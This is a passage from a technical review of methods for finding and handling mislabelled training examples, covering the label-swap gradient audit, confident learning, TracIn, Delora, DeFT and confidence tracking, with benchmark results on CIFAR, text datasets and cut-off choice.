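Both image benchmarks use models to produce wrong labels. Chong and colleagues credit Algan and Ulusoy with the objection that such noise may bias a benchmark towards similar models. The bias could either penalise or favour them. A detector that tends to make the same mistakes as the rater will score the rater's wrong labels as plausible and miss them. But if the test labels contain the same mistakes, a similar model gains by repeating them.

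Algan and Ulusoy repeated their Fashion-MNIST experiments with a simpler type of network and found consistent results, which is some evidence that model-made noise also lowers the accuracy of networks unlike the one that made it. They also found that Co-teaching helped on such noise in CIFAR-100. At a noise rate of 35%, it reached 55% accuracy, compared with 38% for plain training. Small-loss selection can therefore work on model-made noise, and the collapse that Islam and colleagues observed depends on the particular errors their voters made.

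The 2021 framework uses raters of many designs to reduce the influence of any single model, but it does not exclude the design being tested. Of the ten raters for the high-noise CIFAR-10 dataset, two were ResNet50 networks and two were larger versions of ResNet50. Gu and colleagues then trained a ResNet50 on the labels, and did not repeat the comparison without these four raters.

Islam and colleagues used four models as voters for CIFAR-10, including convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. They acknowledge that other voters might favour different wrong classes. Starting from clean images removes disagreements that existed before the damage, but the labels for damaged images still depend on the same four models. It is unknown whether people would also label images with pixel noise as frogs.

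Comparisons with human labels are less conclusive than they seem. Gu and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and multiplied the human errors to match each noise rate. They measured distance on a scale from 0 (identical label distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Their medium-noise dataset was 0.301 from the human labels, modestly closer than random flips at 0.335. Islam and colleagues report 0.227 for snow at a similar noise rate and conclude that their noise is closer to human error. But their figures for the rater datasets are identical to those of Gu and colleagues, and they do not mention multiplying the human errors when measuring their own noise. The two sets of distances may therefore have different reference points.

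Chong and colleagues avoid the problem in TweetNLP, where people made every error. Across several families of language model, those with lower task loss also found more of these errors, so the advantage was not limited to one design. In the review experiments, models flagged possible errors and people judged them. This keeps the precision figures reliable, but errors that no detector flagged remain uncounted. Chong and colleagues also warn against using a model to clean a test set meant for comparing models, since the cleaning may favour models similar to the one that did it.

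Some fine-tuning data is labelled by a model, so its real errors are the model's. For one of the six label sets in *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to mark the names in each sentence, and 45.6% of its labels were wrong by their measure. A model fine-tuned on these labels scored 62.6, compared with 68.6 for one fine-tuned on class-dependent noise with the same pattern of confusions. This 6.0-point gap was the largest among the six label sets.

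## Looking for wrong labels after the model has memorised them

A wrong label has a high loss only while the model still predicts a different one. Developers who train their own model can compute the losses with a copy saved early in training. Someone who takes over a finished model may have only its final weights and its training data, and by then the model has often memorised the wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the usual scores deteriorate in this situation and proposes one that deteriorates less, the label-swap audit.

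Their main test data are CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which Wei, Zhu and colleagues made for *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) by paying crowd workers to relabel the CIFAR training images. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. The first worker's answers ("random-1") are wrong for 17.2% of the images, and a majority vote ("aggregate") is wrong for 9.0%. A third version, "worst", uses a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one, so 40.2% of its labels are wrong. Building this version requires the true labels, but each error is one that a worker actually made. CIFAR-100N has one worker's answer per image, and 40.2% of these are also wrong.

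### The same score at epoch 2 and epoch 40

Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-S, a small vision transformer pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, for 40 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy, and saved the model after epochs 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40. With the "worst" labels, the AUC for separating wrong labels from right ones by their loss fell from 0.980 after epoch 2 to 0.757 after epoch 40. By then, the model predicted the wrong label it had been trained on for 99% of the mislabelled examples.

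Counting the wrong labels became even harder. A simple estimate of the noise rate is the share of training examples on which the model's prediction differs from the label. In a sample of 5,000 images, 39.4% of the labels were wrong. The model-based estimate was 39.5% after epoch 2 but 0.6% after epoch 40.

Random flips also become harder to find, though less so than human errors at moderate noise rates. With 20% random flips in CIFAR-10, the AUC of the loss fell from 0.999 to 0.929. With the human random-1 labels, which contain slightly fewer errors, it fell from 0.993 to 0.842. This fits an earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that a network memorised human errors more easily than class-dependent noise with the same transition matrix.

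### Why a memorised label looks right

The explanation lies in the gradient. Let $f_c$ be the model's logit for class $c$ and $p_c$ the corresponding probability. For an example with label $y$, the gradient of the loss $-\log p_y$ is

$$\nabla \ell = \sum_c \big(p_c - \mathbf 1[c=y]\big)\,\nabla f_c ,$$

where $\mathbf 1[c=y]$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The label affects the gradient only through this difference between prediction and target, as *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) points out. Separating the labelled class from the rest gives

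$$\nabla \ell = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla \varphi_y, \qquad \varphi_y = f_y - \sum_{c\neq y} r_c f_c, \qquad r_c=\frac{p_c}{1-p_y}.$$

The weights $r_c$ sum to 1 and are treated as constants in the derivative. So $\varphi_y$ is the label's logit minus a weighted average of the other logits, and the factor $1-p_y$ is the total probability the model assigns to the other classes.

If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", the model might give "dog" a probability of 0.05 early in training, for a loss of 3.0 and a factor of 0.95. Once it has memorised the label, the probability might be 0.999, with a loss and a factor of about 0.001 each. If $\nabla\varphi_y$ stays about the same size, the gradient is then 950 times smaller. Self-influence at a single checkpoint is the square of the gradient's length, so it is about 900,000 times smaller. A correctly labelled dog with a probability of 0.999 has the same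 loss and factor.

AUC depends only on the order of the values, not their size. Wrong labels still tend to have slightly larger losses, which keeps the AUC of the loss above 0.5, but the order is now much less reliable. The gradient scores have the same weakness. On the "worst" labels at epoch 40, the gradient norm had an AUC of 0.748 and self-influence 0.747.

Earlier work on influence had found the same factor. Pruthi and colleagues noted that gradients are small at late checkpoints and recommended using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling quickly. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, described a "low-loss penalty" that causes influence methods to miss examples the model predicts confidently. They removed it by scaling gradients to the same length, to find examples that an attacker had planted in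 the training data.

Even so, measuring self-influence after training is still commonly recommended, for example in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). It can work when errors are few and random. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) reports that, with 1% or 5% random flips, wrong labels still had clearly larger gradients after training in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values. The difference was smaller in networks without it. Under heavy human noise, self-influence was weak even with batch normalisation. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, which has batch normalisation, self-influence had an AUC of 0.693 on the "worst" labels and 0.684 on CIFAR-100N.

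### The label-swap audit

Dividing a gradient by its own size cancels the factor $1-p_y$. The audit takes the absolute value of every entry in the gradient $g_i(y)$ of example $i$ under label $y$, then divides by their sum:

$$q_i(y)=\frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y)\rVert_1}=\frac{|\nabla\varphi_y|}{\lVert\nabla\varphi_y\rVert_1}.$$

The result is the example's gradient allocation, the share of the gradient that falls on each parameter. An earlier paper, *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), introduced it and proved the cancellation for two classes. With two classes, the factor that cancels is at most $e^{-\varphi}$, so it is smaller than 0.00005 when the lead $\varphi$ is 10.

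The algebra shows that memorisation cannot shrink the allocation. But training also changes $\nabla\varphi_y$, so a mislabelled cat's allocation may no longer resemble those of other cats, and this has to be tested. The audit works as follows.

1. Compute $q_i(y_i)$ for every example under its observed label $y_i$, using only certain layers in the last four blocks of the network. In ViT-S these have about 2.95 million parameters.
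2. For each class $c$, average the allocations of all examples labelled $c$. Call this mean $\mu_c$.
3. Measure how much better the example fits its own label than any other class, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction). When comparing an example with its own class, leave it out of the mean:

$$m_i(y)=\cos\big(q_i(y),\mu_y\big)-\max_{c\neq y}\cos\big(q_i(y),\mu_c\big).$$

4. Find the other class $a_i$ whose mean is closest to $q_i(y_i)$.
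5. Compute the gradient again as if the label were $a_i$, and flag the example if $m_i(a_i)>m_i(y_i)$.

The second gradient helps because a layer's gradient combines two things: the activations coming into the layer, which depend on the picture, and the error signal coming back, which depends on the label. The cat labelled "dog" has a cat's activations and a dog's error signal, so it matches neither class well. With the label "cat", both parts match the other cats. Some invented similarities show how the rule then decides:

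| Picture and label used | Similarity to "dog" mean | Similarity to "cat" mean | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, observed label "dog" | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Same cat, label "cat" | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Dog, observed label "dog" | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Same dog, label "cat" | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

The audit flags the cat, because its margin rises from 0.04 to 0.25, and keeps the dog. A rule that flagged only negative margins would have missed the cat. On the "worst" labels, that simpler rule found 64% of the errors, and the label swap found 72%. The label swap needs no cut-off, and the class $a_i$ is also a suggested correction. In the median of the 19 image settings with known true classes, $a_i$ was the true class for 73% of the wrong labels.

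With only two classes, however, the swap makes no difference. By the formula for $\nabla\ell$, the gradients under the two labels are multiples of the same vector with opposite signs, so their allocations are identical. The rule then reduces to checking whether the first margin is negative, apart from the small effect of leaving the example out of its own class mean.

The audit's success depends on normalisation, absolute values and the choice of layers. On the "worst" labels at epoch 40, its AUC was 0.965, compared with 0.784 without normalisation and 0.765 when the normalised gradients kept their signs. *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* defends absolute values as a practical choice, since the signs can reverse between nearby checkpoints. Using only the final classification layer gave an AUC of 0.618, and using only the last block gave 0.919. Li and colleagues suggest that memorising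 labels changes the final features more than the activations in earlier blocks.

### What the competing methods need

The audit uses the final model and its labelled training examples. TracIn, which adds up self-influence over training, also needs saved checkpoints. Confident learning needs cross-validation and knowledge of how the original model was trained. For the cross-validation, Li and colleagues trained four more models for 10 epochs each, which took about 23 minutes on CIFAR, compared with 14 seconds for auditing 5,000 images. The table gives AUCs for ViT-S.

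| Labels | Loss, epoch 2 | Loss, epoch 40 | TracIn, five checkpoints | Confident learning | Label swap, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N aggregate | 0.990 | 0.880 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10N random-1 | 0.993 | 0.842 | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10N worst | 0.980 | 0.757 | 0.934 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% random flips | 0.999 | 0.929 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% random flips | 0.992 | 0.757 | 0.842 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
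| CIFAR-100N | 0.932 | 0.799 | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.912 |

In five of the six rows, the plain loss at epoch 2 beats the audit at epoch 40. A developer who saved an early checkpoint can therefore do very well with the score that takes the least compute. Applying the label swap to that checkpoint usually does slightly better, with an AUC of 0.992 on the "worst" labels.

The full comparison covers 22 combinations of noisy image labels and a network, either ViT-S or ConvNeXt-T. In all 22, the audit had the highest AUC of the scores that use only the final model. Its mean AUC was 0.949, compared with 0.838 for the loss and 0.935 for TracIn, though the difference from TracIn was not statistically significant. The audit beat TracIn in all ten settings with randomly flipped labels, but TracIn did better in nine of the twelve with labels from people or web searches. For a developer who has real labelling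 errors and saved checkpoints, TracIn would probably work better than the averages suggest.

Confident learning avoids the memorisation problem because each prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that label. Its mean AUC over the 11 ViT-S settings was 0.969, compared with 0.958 for the audit, again not a significant difference. The audit's flags were more precise in all 11 settings, with an average precision of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for confident learning.

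An audit can also work poorly if the checkpoint is too early. Li and colleagues trained ViT-S on 1,000 species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, after changing 40% of the labels to a related species. The audit's AUC rose from 0.756 at epoch 2 to 0.852 at epoch 40, and its precision rose from 0.56 to 0.84. With only 50 pictures per species, the model probably hadn't learned to tell many species apart after two epochs, which would make correctly labelled examples look suspicious too.

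### Estimating the noise rate

The share of examples that a detector flags can serve as an estimate, or reading, of the noise rate. Suppose there are $N$ examples and a share $\rho$ of their labels is wrong. A detector with recall $R$ flags $\rho R N$ of the wrong labels. If its precision is $P$, these make up a share $P$ of everything it flags, so it flags $\rho R N/P$ examples in total. Dividing by $N$ gives

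$$\text{reading}=\rho\,\frac{R}{P}.$$

The audit's estimate of the share of wrong labels is correct when recall equals precision, even if both are low. On the "worst" labels, 1,970 of the 5,000 sampled labels were wrong. At epoch 40 the audit had a recall of 71.6% and a precision of 97.3%, so it found about 1,410 wrong labels and flagged about 40 right ones. It therefore estimated that 29% of the labels were wrong, ten points below the true 39.4%, even though its AUC was 0.965. On CIFAR-100N the AUC was 0.912, but recall was only 44.7% and the estimate was 19.2%, less than half of the true 41.3%.

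A detector can estimate the share of wrong labels well even if it is poor at identifying which ones are wrong. In Food-101N, where the labels come from web searches, 19.2% of the sampled labels were wrong. Confident learning flagged 19.8% of the sample, but only 46% of its flags were correct. It therefore found just under half of the wrong labels and wrongly flagged about as many correct labels as the errors it missed.

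Li and colleagues describe the audit's reading of a memorised model as a lower bound on the noise rate. This would help a buyer reject a batch of labels with too many errors, but the bound holds only if recall is below precision, and a buyer without true labels knows neither. It failed on the 1,000 iNaturalist species with 40% random flips, where recall was 97.4% and precision 91.6%, so the audit's reading was 42.5%. The buyer can still measure the model's accuracy on the training labels. If it is close to 100%, the model has memorised them, and a low reading is weak evidence that they are clean.

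### Retraining without the flagged examples

To test whether the flags are useful, Li and colleagues removed the flagged examples and trained again with the same settings and random seed. For comparison, they removed the same number of examples at random, the same number with the highest final loss, or everything that confident learning flagged. These are the accuracies of ViT-S on clean test images, in per cent:

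| Training labels | Nothing removed | Random examples | Highest loss | Confident learning | Label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N worst | 72.1 | 73.0 | 81.0 | 90.5 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% random flips | 48.1 | 49.9 | 75.5 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100N | 68.9 | 68.9 | 73.0 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% random flips | 54.1 | 54.8 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 86.9 |

Removing the examples that the audit flagged improved accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing random examples changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, so the gains come from which examples were removed. On clean datasets, the audit removed at most 1.2% of the examples and accuracy barely changed.

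Across the 11 ViT-S settings, the audit averaged 90.2% and confident learning 90.3%. But confident learning was ahead on all six sets of human or web labels, and the audit was ahead on four of the five sets with random flips. CIFAR-100N shows why more precise flags need not give a better model. Confident learning removed 33.6% of that training set, and 84% of the images it removed were mislabelled, or about 70% of all the errors. The audit removed 20.6%, of which 96% were mislabelled, or about half of the errors. The errors the audit left in evidently did more harm than the extra correctly labelled images that confident learning removed.

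The largest gains also depend on an unusually weak starting point. All of these models were trained well past the epoch at which test accuracy peaked, so that they would memorise the errors. Stopping earlier could have avoided some of the damage, but the comparison does not include a model trained that way. The 46.6-point gain with 60% random flips is therefore over a model that most developers would not have kept.

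### Errors between similar classes

Class-dependent noise between similar classes, also called asymmetric noise, should be harder to detect than random flips. Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in five CIFAR-10 classes to a fixed partner, such as truck to automobile. In CIFAR-100 they did this to every class, choosing the partner from the same superclass, a group of related classes such as trees. After ViT-S had memorised the labels, the AUCs were:

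| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.809 | 0.590 |
| TracIn, five checkpoints | 0.909 | 0.709 |
| Confident learning | 0.919 | 0.691 |
| Label swap | 0.992 | 0.935 |

Confident learning does poorly on CIFAR-100 even though its theory assumes class-dependent noise. Northcutt and colleagues prove that it finds every error if the predicted probabilities match the noise rates exactly and the right label is the most common one for each class. Their formulas show that this leaves little room for error. Suppose 40% of maples are labelled "oak", and 40% of the images of another tree are labelled "maple". An ideal model gives every maple a probability of 0.6 for "maple" and 0.4 for "oak". The threshold for each class is its average probability among the images with that label, which for "maple" is $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$.

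Right labels therefore have a probability of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4, with the threshold between them at 0.52. A prediction that is 0.08 too low is enough to push a right label below the threshold. With 40% random flips over 100 classes, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.004, and the threshold is about 0.36. Real predictions are much less accurate than these ideal ones, particularly for classes that look alike. On the asymmetric CIFAR-100 labels, confident learning had a precision of only 56%, compared with 95% for the audit. Recall was similar, at 67% for confident learning and 64% for the audit.

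The audit does much worse when human annotators confuse the classes. In CIFAR-100N, 35% of the wrong labels name another class in the true class's superclass. With ViT-S at epoch 40, the audit found 28% of these errors, compared with 54% of the errors that named a class in a different superclass. Auditing all 50,000 images to get better class means raised the 28% only to 34%.

Similarity between the classes cannot be the whole reason, because the audit found 64% of the simulated errors, which also stayed within a superclass. Another possible reason is that people tend to mislabel difficult images, whereas the simulation picks images at random from each class, including many that are easy to recognise. A test on CIFAR-10H supports this explanation. Li and colleagues trained on one randomly chosen annotator's label for each image. Where at least 90% of annotators agreed with the true class,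 the audit found 39% of the wrong labels. On the other, more difficult images, which had 62% of the errors, it found only 11% to 18%.

### Results on text

The audit is also considerably weaker on text. Li and colleagues tested it on three language models in nine settings, three with real human errors in news topic labels and six with 40% of labels flipped at random in tasks such as judging a film review's sentiment. Its mean AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for the other scores that use only the final model and 0.760 for TracIn, which uses training checkpoints.

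Four of the nine settings have only two classes, where swapping the label leaves the allocation unchanged. Their mean AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.76 for the other five. The lack of a second comparison may explain part of the low AUC, but the settings with more classes also scored far below most image results. All nine are classification tasks, so they give no direct evidence about wrong answers in datasets of written replies.

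After RoBERTa had memorised the news data, the audit's flags caught about 2% of the human labelling errors. Its AUC was 0.765, but it flagged only 0.6% to 1.0% of the examples, depending on the run, when 37.4% were wrong. On the tasks with random flips, the audit estimated noise rates of 40.2% to 46.8% after the first epoch, against true rates of 38.8% to 40.1%. Once the models had memorised the wrong labels, most of its estimates fell to 12% or less.

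## Turning a score into a decision: cut-offs and temperatures

A detector scores examples by how suspicious their labels look, and a developer then has to decide how to use the scores. Removing examples requires a cut-off, while down-weighting them usually requires a temperature, which controls how sharply the weights fall as suspicion rises. The best value of either depends on how many labels are wrong, which a developer with real data rarely knows.

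### Why a cut-off does not carry over

The same cut-off gives lower precision when wrong labels are rarer. If a detector catches 90% of the wrong labels and wrongly flags 10% of the right ones, its precision is 86% at 40% noise but only 32% at 5% noise. With noise rate $\rho$, recall $R$ and a share $F$ of right labels flagged by mistake, precision is

$$P=\frac{\rho R}{\rho R+(1-\rho)F}.$$

The cut-off should therefore be stricter when errors are rarer. Let $f_{\text{wrong}}(s)$ and $f_{\text{right}}(s)$ describe how common a score $s$ is among wrong and right labels. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an example with this score is mislabelled are

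$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{f_{\text{wrong}}(s)}{f_{\text{right}}(s)}.$$

At 40% noise, a label is probably wrong if its score is more than 1.5 times as common among wrong labels as among right ones. At 5% noise, the score has to be more than 19 times as common. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, moving the cut-off from a point that catches 90% of wrong labels and flags 10% of right ones to the 19-times point lowers those rates to 55% and 0.8%. Out of 1,000 examples at 5% noise, the detector then flags 28 wrong labels and 7 right ones, instead of 45 and 95.

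*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) tests a real detector, RACT, at a range of cut-offs on AG-News with 30% noise, and its results can be used to estimate this effect. RACT uses two low-rank adapters (small sets of weights added to a frozen model) with different capacities. The last column below is calculated from the formula for precision, assuming that recall and the share of correct labels flagged stay the same.

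| Cut-off | Recall | Precision at 30% noise | Precision at 5% noise (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.3% | 98.2% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 78.8% | 95.1% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 89.2% | 91.5% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 97.2% | 76.5% | 29% |

At 30% noise, a cut-off of 0.3 gave the best F1, 90.3. At 5% noise, the same cut-off would give an F1 of about 70, and a cut-off of 0.1 would do better, at about 75. In practice the examples' scores would change too, because the noise rate affects what the model learns.

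A detector that almost never flags a correct label stays precise even when the noise rate is low. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) reports nearly perfect detection on MNIST with 10% noise, because the network's features separated the digits well. Where the features separated the classes less well, the framework still caught most of the wrong labels but also removed correctly labelled examples near the class boundaries.

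How strict a cut-off is depends on the scale of the score, so a higher cut-off isn't always stricter. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives an example from outside label noise, comparing two detectors that look for jumps in a randomly drifting series. Both divide the change over two minutes by a measure of normal variation. The first divides by the variation over one second and uses a cut-off of 10. The second divides by the variation expected over the full 120 seconds, which is $\sqrt{120}$ times larger, and uses a cut-off of 3. On the second detector's scale, the first cut-off is only 0.91, so the first detector flags 36% of the windows without a jump, compared with 0.27% for the second. With jumps in 2% of the windows, precision was 5.3% for the first detector and 88.2% for the second.

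Removing a fixed share of the examples, as Co-teaching does, avoids a cut-off on the score but requires knowing the noise rate. If a developer removes 20% of a dataset in which 5% of the labels are wrong, at least three-quarters of the removed examples are correctly labelled, however good the detector. Pickler and colleagues use a test that removes as many examples as there are errors. Random removal, a useful baseline for this test, leaves 60% of the errors at 40% noise and 95% at 5% noise.

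The noise rate can be estimated from an early checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that after two epochs their label-swap audit estimated the share of wrong labels to within 1.7 percentage points at every noise level from 0% to 58%.

### Delora's learned cut-off

When a model selects its own training examples, the errors caused by a badly placed cut-off tend to persist. If a wrong label passes the cut-off, the model trains on it in the next round, which lowers its loss and makes it more likely to pass again. The model doesn't train on correct labels that miss the cut-off, so their loss stays high. Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, call this a vicious cycle. Their method, Delora, uses one model to select the examples and trains another on them.

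The selecting model has two low-rank adapters. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, an adapter learns a change

$$\Delta W = BA,$$

where $B$ is $m\times r$, $A$ is $r\times n$ and the rank $r$ is small. With $m=n=4{,}096$ and Delora's rank of 32, this takes about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. One adapter is meant to memorise the correctly labelled examples and the other the mislabelled ones. Delora keeps an example if its loss with the clean adapter is lower than its loss with the noisy adapter. The noisy adapter thus gives every example its own cut-off.

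Since the loss is $-\log p$, this rule has a simple form in probabilities. Let $p_c$ and $p_n$ be the probabilities that the clean and noisy adapters give to the observed label. The estimated chance that the label is right is

$$\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_n},$$

and Delora keeps the example if this exceeds one half. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus signs before the losses and would select the opposite examples.) A difficult but correctly labelled question might get 0.3 from the clean adapter and 0.1 from the noisy one. Its loss of 1.2 could fail a fixed cut-off, but its score is 0.75, so it stays. A wrong label with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.4 scores 0.11, and Delora flags it.

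Two mechanisms push the adapters apart. The first is a penalty on how much each adapter changes from one epoch to the next,

$$t^{h_1}\lVert\text{change in clean adapter}\rVert+t^{-h_2}\lVert\text{change in noisy adapter}\rVert,$$

where $t$ is the epoch. The clean adapter becomes harder to change as training goes on and the noisy one easier, because networks tend to learn right labels first. The second mechanism is direct training on examples of right and wrong labels. For right labels, Delora uses texts where GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, chooses the same label as the dataset. For wrong labels, it changes labels at random.

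Adding a second adapter without the penalties lowers test accuracy. On TREC, a set of questions in six categories, with 20% of the labels flipped at random, an ordinary adapter reached 95.2%, two adapters without the penalties reached 82.3%, and two adapters with both penalties reached 98.5%.

Yuan and colleagues report precision and recall for selecting right labels, which makes it hard to see how poorly their small-loss baseline did. On TREC with 40% random flips, the baseline's precision was 60.2%, while keeping examples at random would give 60%. Out of 1,000 examples, the baseline flags about 51 of the 400 wrong labels, along with 73 right ones. Delora flags about 396 wrong labels and 21 right ones, a recall of 99% and a precision of 95% for finding wrong labels. Small-loss selection normally does well on random flips, so part of Delora's lead probably comes from a baseline that was working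 badly.

The accuracies after retraining include those of NoiseAL, a stronger competitor that also uses a large language model. The model was Llama 3.1 8B in every column except GPT-4o's. SST-2 and SST-5 contain sentences from film reviews, labelled with two and five grades of sentiment respectively, and AlleNoise contains short texts in 5,692 categories.

| Dataset and noise | Plain training | Co-teaching | NoiseAL | Delora | GPT-4o alone | Clean labels |
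|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 40% random flips | 90.2 | 91.0 | 96.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 98.6 |
| SST-2, 40% random flips | 64.6 | 67.2 | 86.3 | 95.8 | 91.5 | 97.0 |
| SST-5, 40% random flips | 49.6 | 49.7 | 50.5 | 55.6 | 70.5 | 58.1 |
| Hausa news, 50% real errors | 49.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 60.1 | – | – |
| Yorùbá news, 33% real errors | 67.0 | 66.2 | 72.1 | 78.6 | – | – |
| AlleNoise, 15% real errors | 65.8 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 76.3 | – | – |

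Delora scores about 10 points higher than plain training on each of the three real datasets, where Co-teaching scores slightly lower than plain training. Delora's gains cannot all come from the learned cut-off, because GPT-4o relabels the flagged examples after selection, using some of the kept ones in its prompt as a guide. On TREC with 40% of each class's labels moved to the next class, plain training scored 87.4%, Delora without the relabelled examples scored 91.5%, and full Delora scored 97.4%, so relabelling accounts for more than half of the ten-point gain. The cut-off's contribution on the real datasets is unknown, because there are no precision and recall figures for them and no scores for GPT-4o alone.

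An experiment with 60% noise shows more clearly how much Delora relies on outside knowledge. When 60% of each TREC class carries the label of the next class, the wrong label is more common than the right one, so a model that fitted the majority label would learn the wrong answer. Even so, 97% of the labels Delora selected were right, most likely because of information from GPT-4o. Test accuracy rose from 56.2% with plain training to only 72.0% with Delora. This may be because GPT-4o relabelled about 62% of the training set, and it classifies only 71% of TREC questions correctly without examples.

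Delora also replaces the cut-off with other settings, whose best values depend on the noise rate. As noise increased on TREC, the best value of the setting $h_2$ rose and that of $h_1$ fell. Yuan and colleagues chose their settings on a clean development set.

### An earlier version for images

Delora's design closely follows DeFT, which Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced for photographs in *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors*. DeFT starts from CLIP, which can compare images with text. It learns a positive and a negative prompt for each class. It keeps an image if the image is more similar to the positive prompt of its labelled class than to the negative one, so the similarity to the negative prompt is the cut-off.

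Wei and colleagues compared this with two simpler rules. Label matching keeps an image only if CLIP, without fine-tuning, predicts the image's existing label. Small-loss selection keeps the images with the lowest losses in each batch, and the experimenters gave it the true noise rate. The table converts their precision and recall into the number of images kept from every 1,000. CUB is a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

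| Dataset and noise | Kept by label matching | Kept by small loss | Kept by DeFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 40% random flips (600 right, 400 wrong) | 383 right, 2 wrong | 567 right, 26 wrong | 587 right, 7 wrong |
| CIFAR-100, 40% instance-dependent (600 right, 400 wrong) | 382 right, 1 wrong | 539 right, 58 wrong | 572 right, 36 wrong |
| CUB, 60% random flips (400 right, 600 wrong) | 212 right, 1 wrong | 328 right, 62 wrong | 386 right, 25 wrong |

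Label matching is very precise but discards more than a third of the correctly labelled CIFAR-100 images and almost half of those in CUB. Its recall barely changes with the noise rate, because it keeps a correct label exactly when CLIP classifies the image correctly. A flipped label passes only if it matches CLIP's wrong prediction, which is rare with 100 or 200 classes.

Small-loss selection does far better here than in the Delora experiments, but DeFT still keeps more correct labels and fewer wrong ones in all three rows, even though it isn't given the noise rate. Its advantage is largest on the bird photographs, where many correctly labelled images have high losses because they are hard to tell apart.

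For real noisy data, Wei and colleagues used the learned cut-off and also required the label to match the model's prediction, because real errors have more complex patterns. With this extra rule, DeFT scored 79.0% on CIFAR-100N, compared with 72.4% for plain fine-tuning and 77.7% for the best competing method. The scores were much closer on WebVision, a set of photographs collected by web search, where DeFT scored 85.1%, plain fine-tuning 84.6% and the best competing method 85.0%.

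### Right labels that are hard to learn

Moving a cut-off cannot separate a mislabelled example from a correctly labelled one with the same loss. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, found many such pairs in the "worst" version of CIFAR-10N. Some correctly labelled images of dogs had average losses above 1.2 over the first 30 epochs, as did many images of cats labelled "dog". A cut-off of 1.2 would discard both groups, and raising it to keep the dogs would also let in mislabelled cats.

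For the difficult dogs, the probability of "dog" rose slowly but faster than that of any other class, whereas for the mislabelled cats, "cat" rose slightly faster than "dog". Correctly labelled examples dominate the early updates, so the predictions for a difficult image shift towards its true class even while its loss is high.

Confidence tracking turns this into a test. For an example labelled $\tilde y$, it records after each epoch $t$ the gap between the probability of the label and that of every other class $c$:

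$$d_c(t)=p_{\tilde y}(t)-p_c(t).$$

It accepts the label if all these gaps trend upward according to the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of epochs and counts how often the later value is higher. The test ignores the size of the increase, so a slow rise from 0.05 to 0.15 can pass as easily as a fast one. At Pan and colleagues' significance level of 0.01, a gap recorded over 30 epochs passes if the later value is higher in at least about 65% of the 435 pairs.

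A developer adds the accepted examples to those that another method selects, so the test can rescue right labels but cannot remove wrong ones. Pan and colleagues combined it with a selector that fits two bell curves to the losses, as DivideMix does. Averaged over four kinds of noise in CIFAR-100, the share of right labels kept rose from 69.3% to 82.4%. These are the test accuracies for the same selector:

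| Noise in CIFAR-100 | Loss only | Loss and confidence tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% random flips | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| 50% random flips | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| 40% moved to a similar class | 65.3% | 68.8% |
| 40% human errors | 60.2% | 62.7% |

The gains are largest for class-dependent and human noise, where wrong labels share patterns and the losses overlap most, but they also depend on the original selector. Adding confidence tracking to AUM raised accuracy by 2.6 points on the class-dependent noise but by only 0.3 points on the human errors. On Food-101N, adding it to the full DivideMix method raised accuracy from 86.5% to 86.8%. The test still has a cut-off, the significance level, but Pan and colleagues report that it has little effect on the results.

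### Weights instead of a cut-off

Reweighting avoids an all-or-nothing decision about the hard cases. A common formula gives example $i$ in a batch the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j/\tau}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is its loss and $\tau$ is the temperature. (In this section $\tau$ always means temperature, and $\rho$ the noise rate.) The weights in a batch add up to 1. A low temperature concentrates them on the examples with the smallest losses, and a high one makes them nearly equal.

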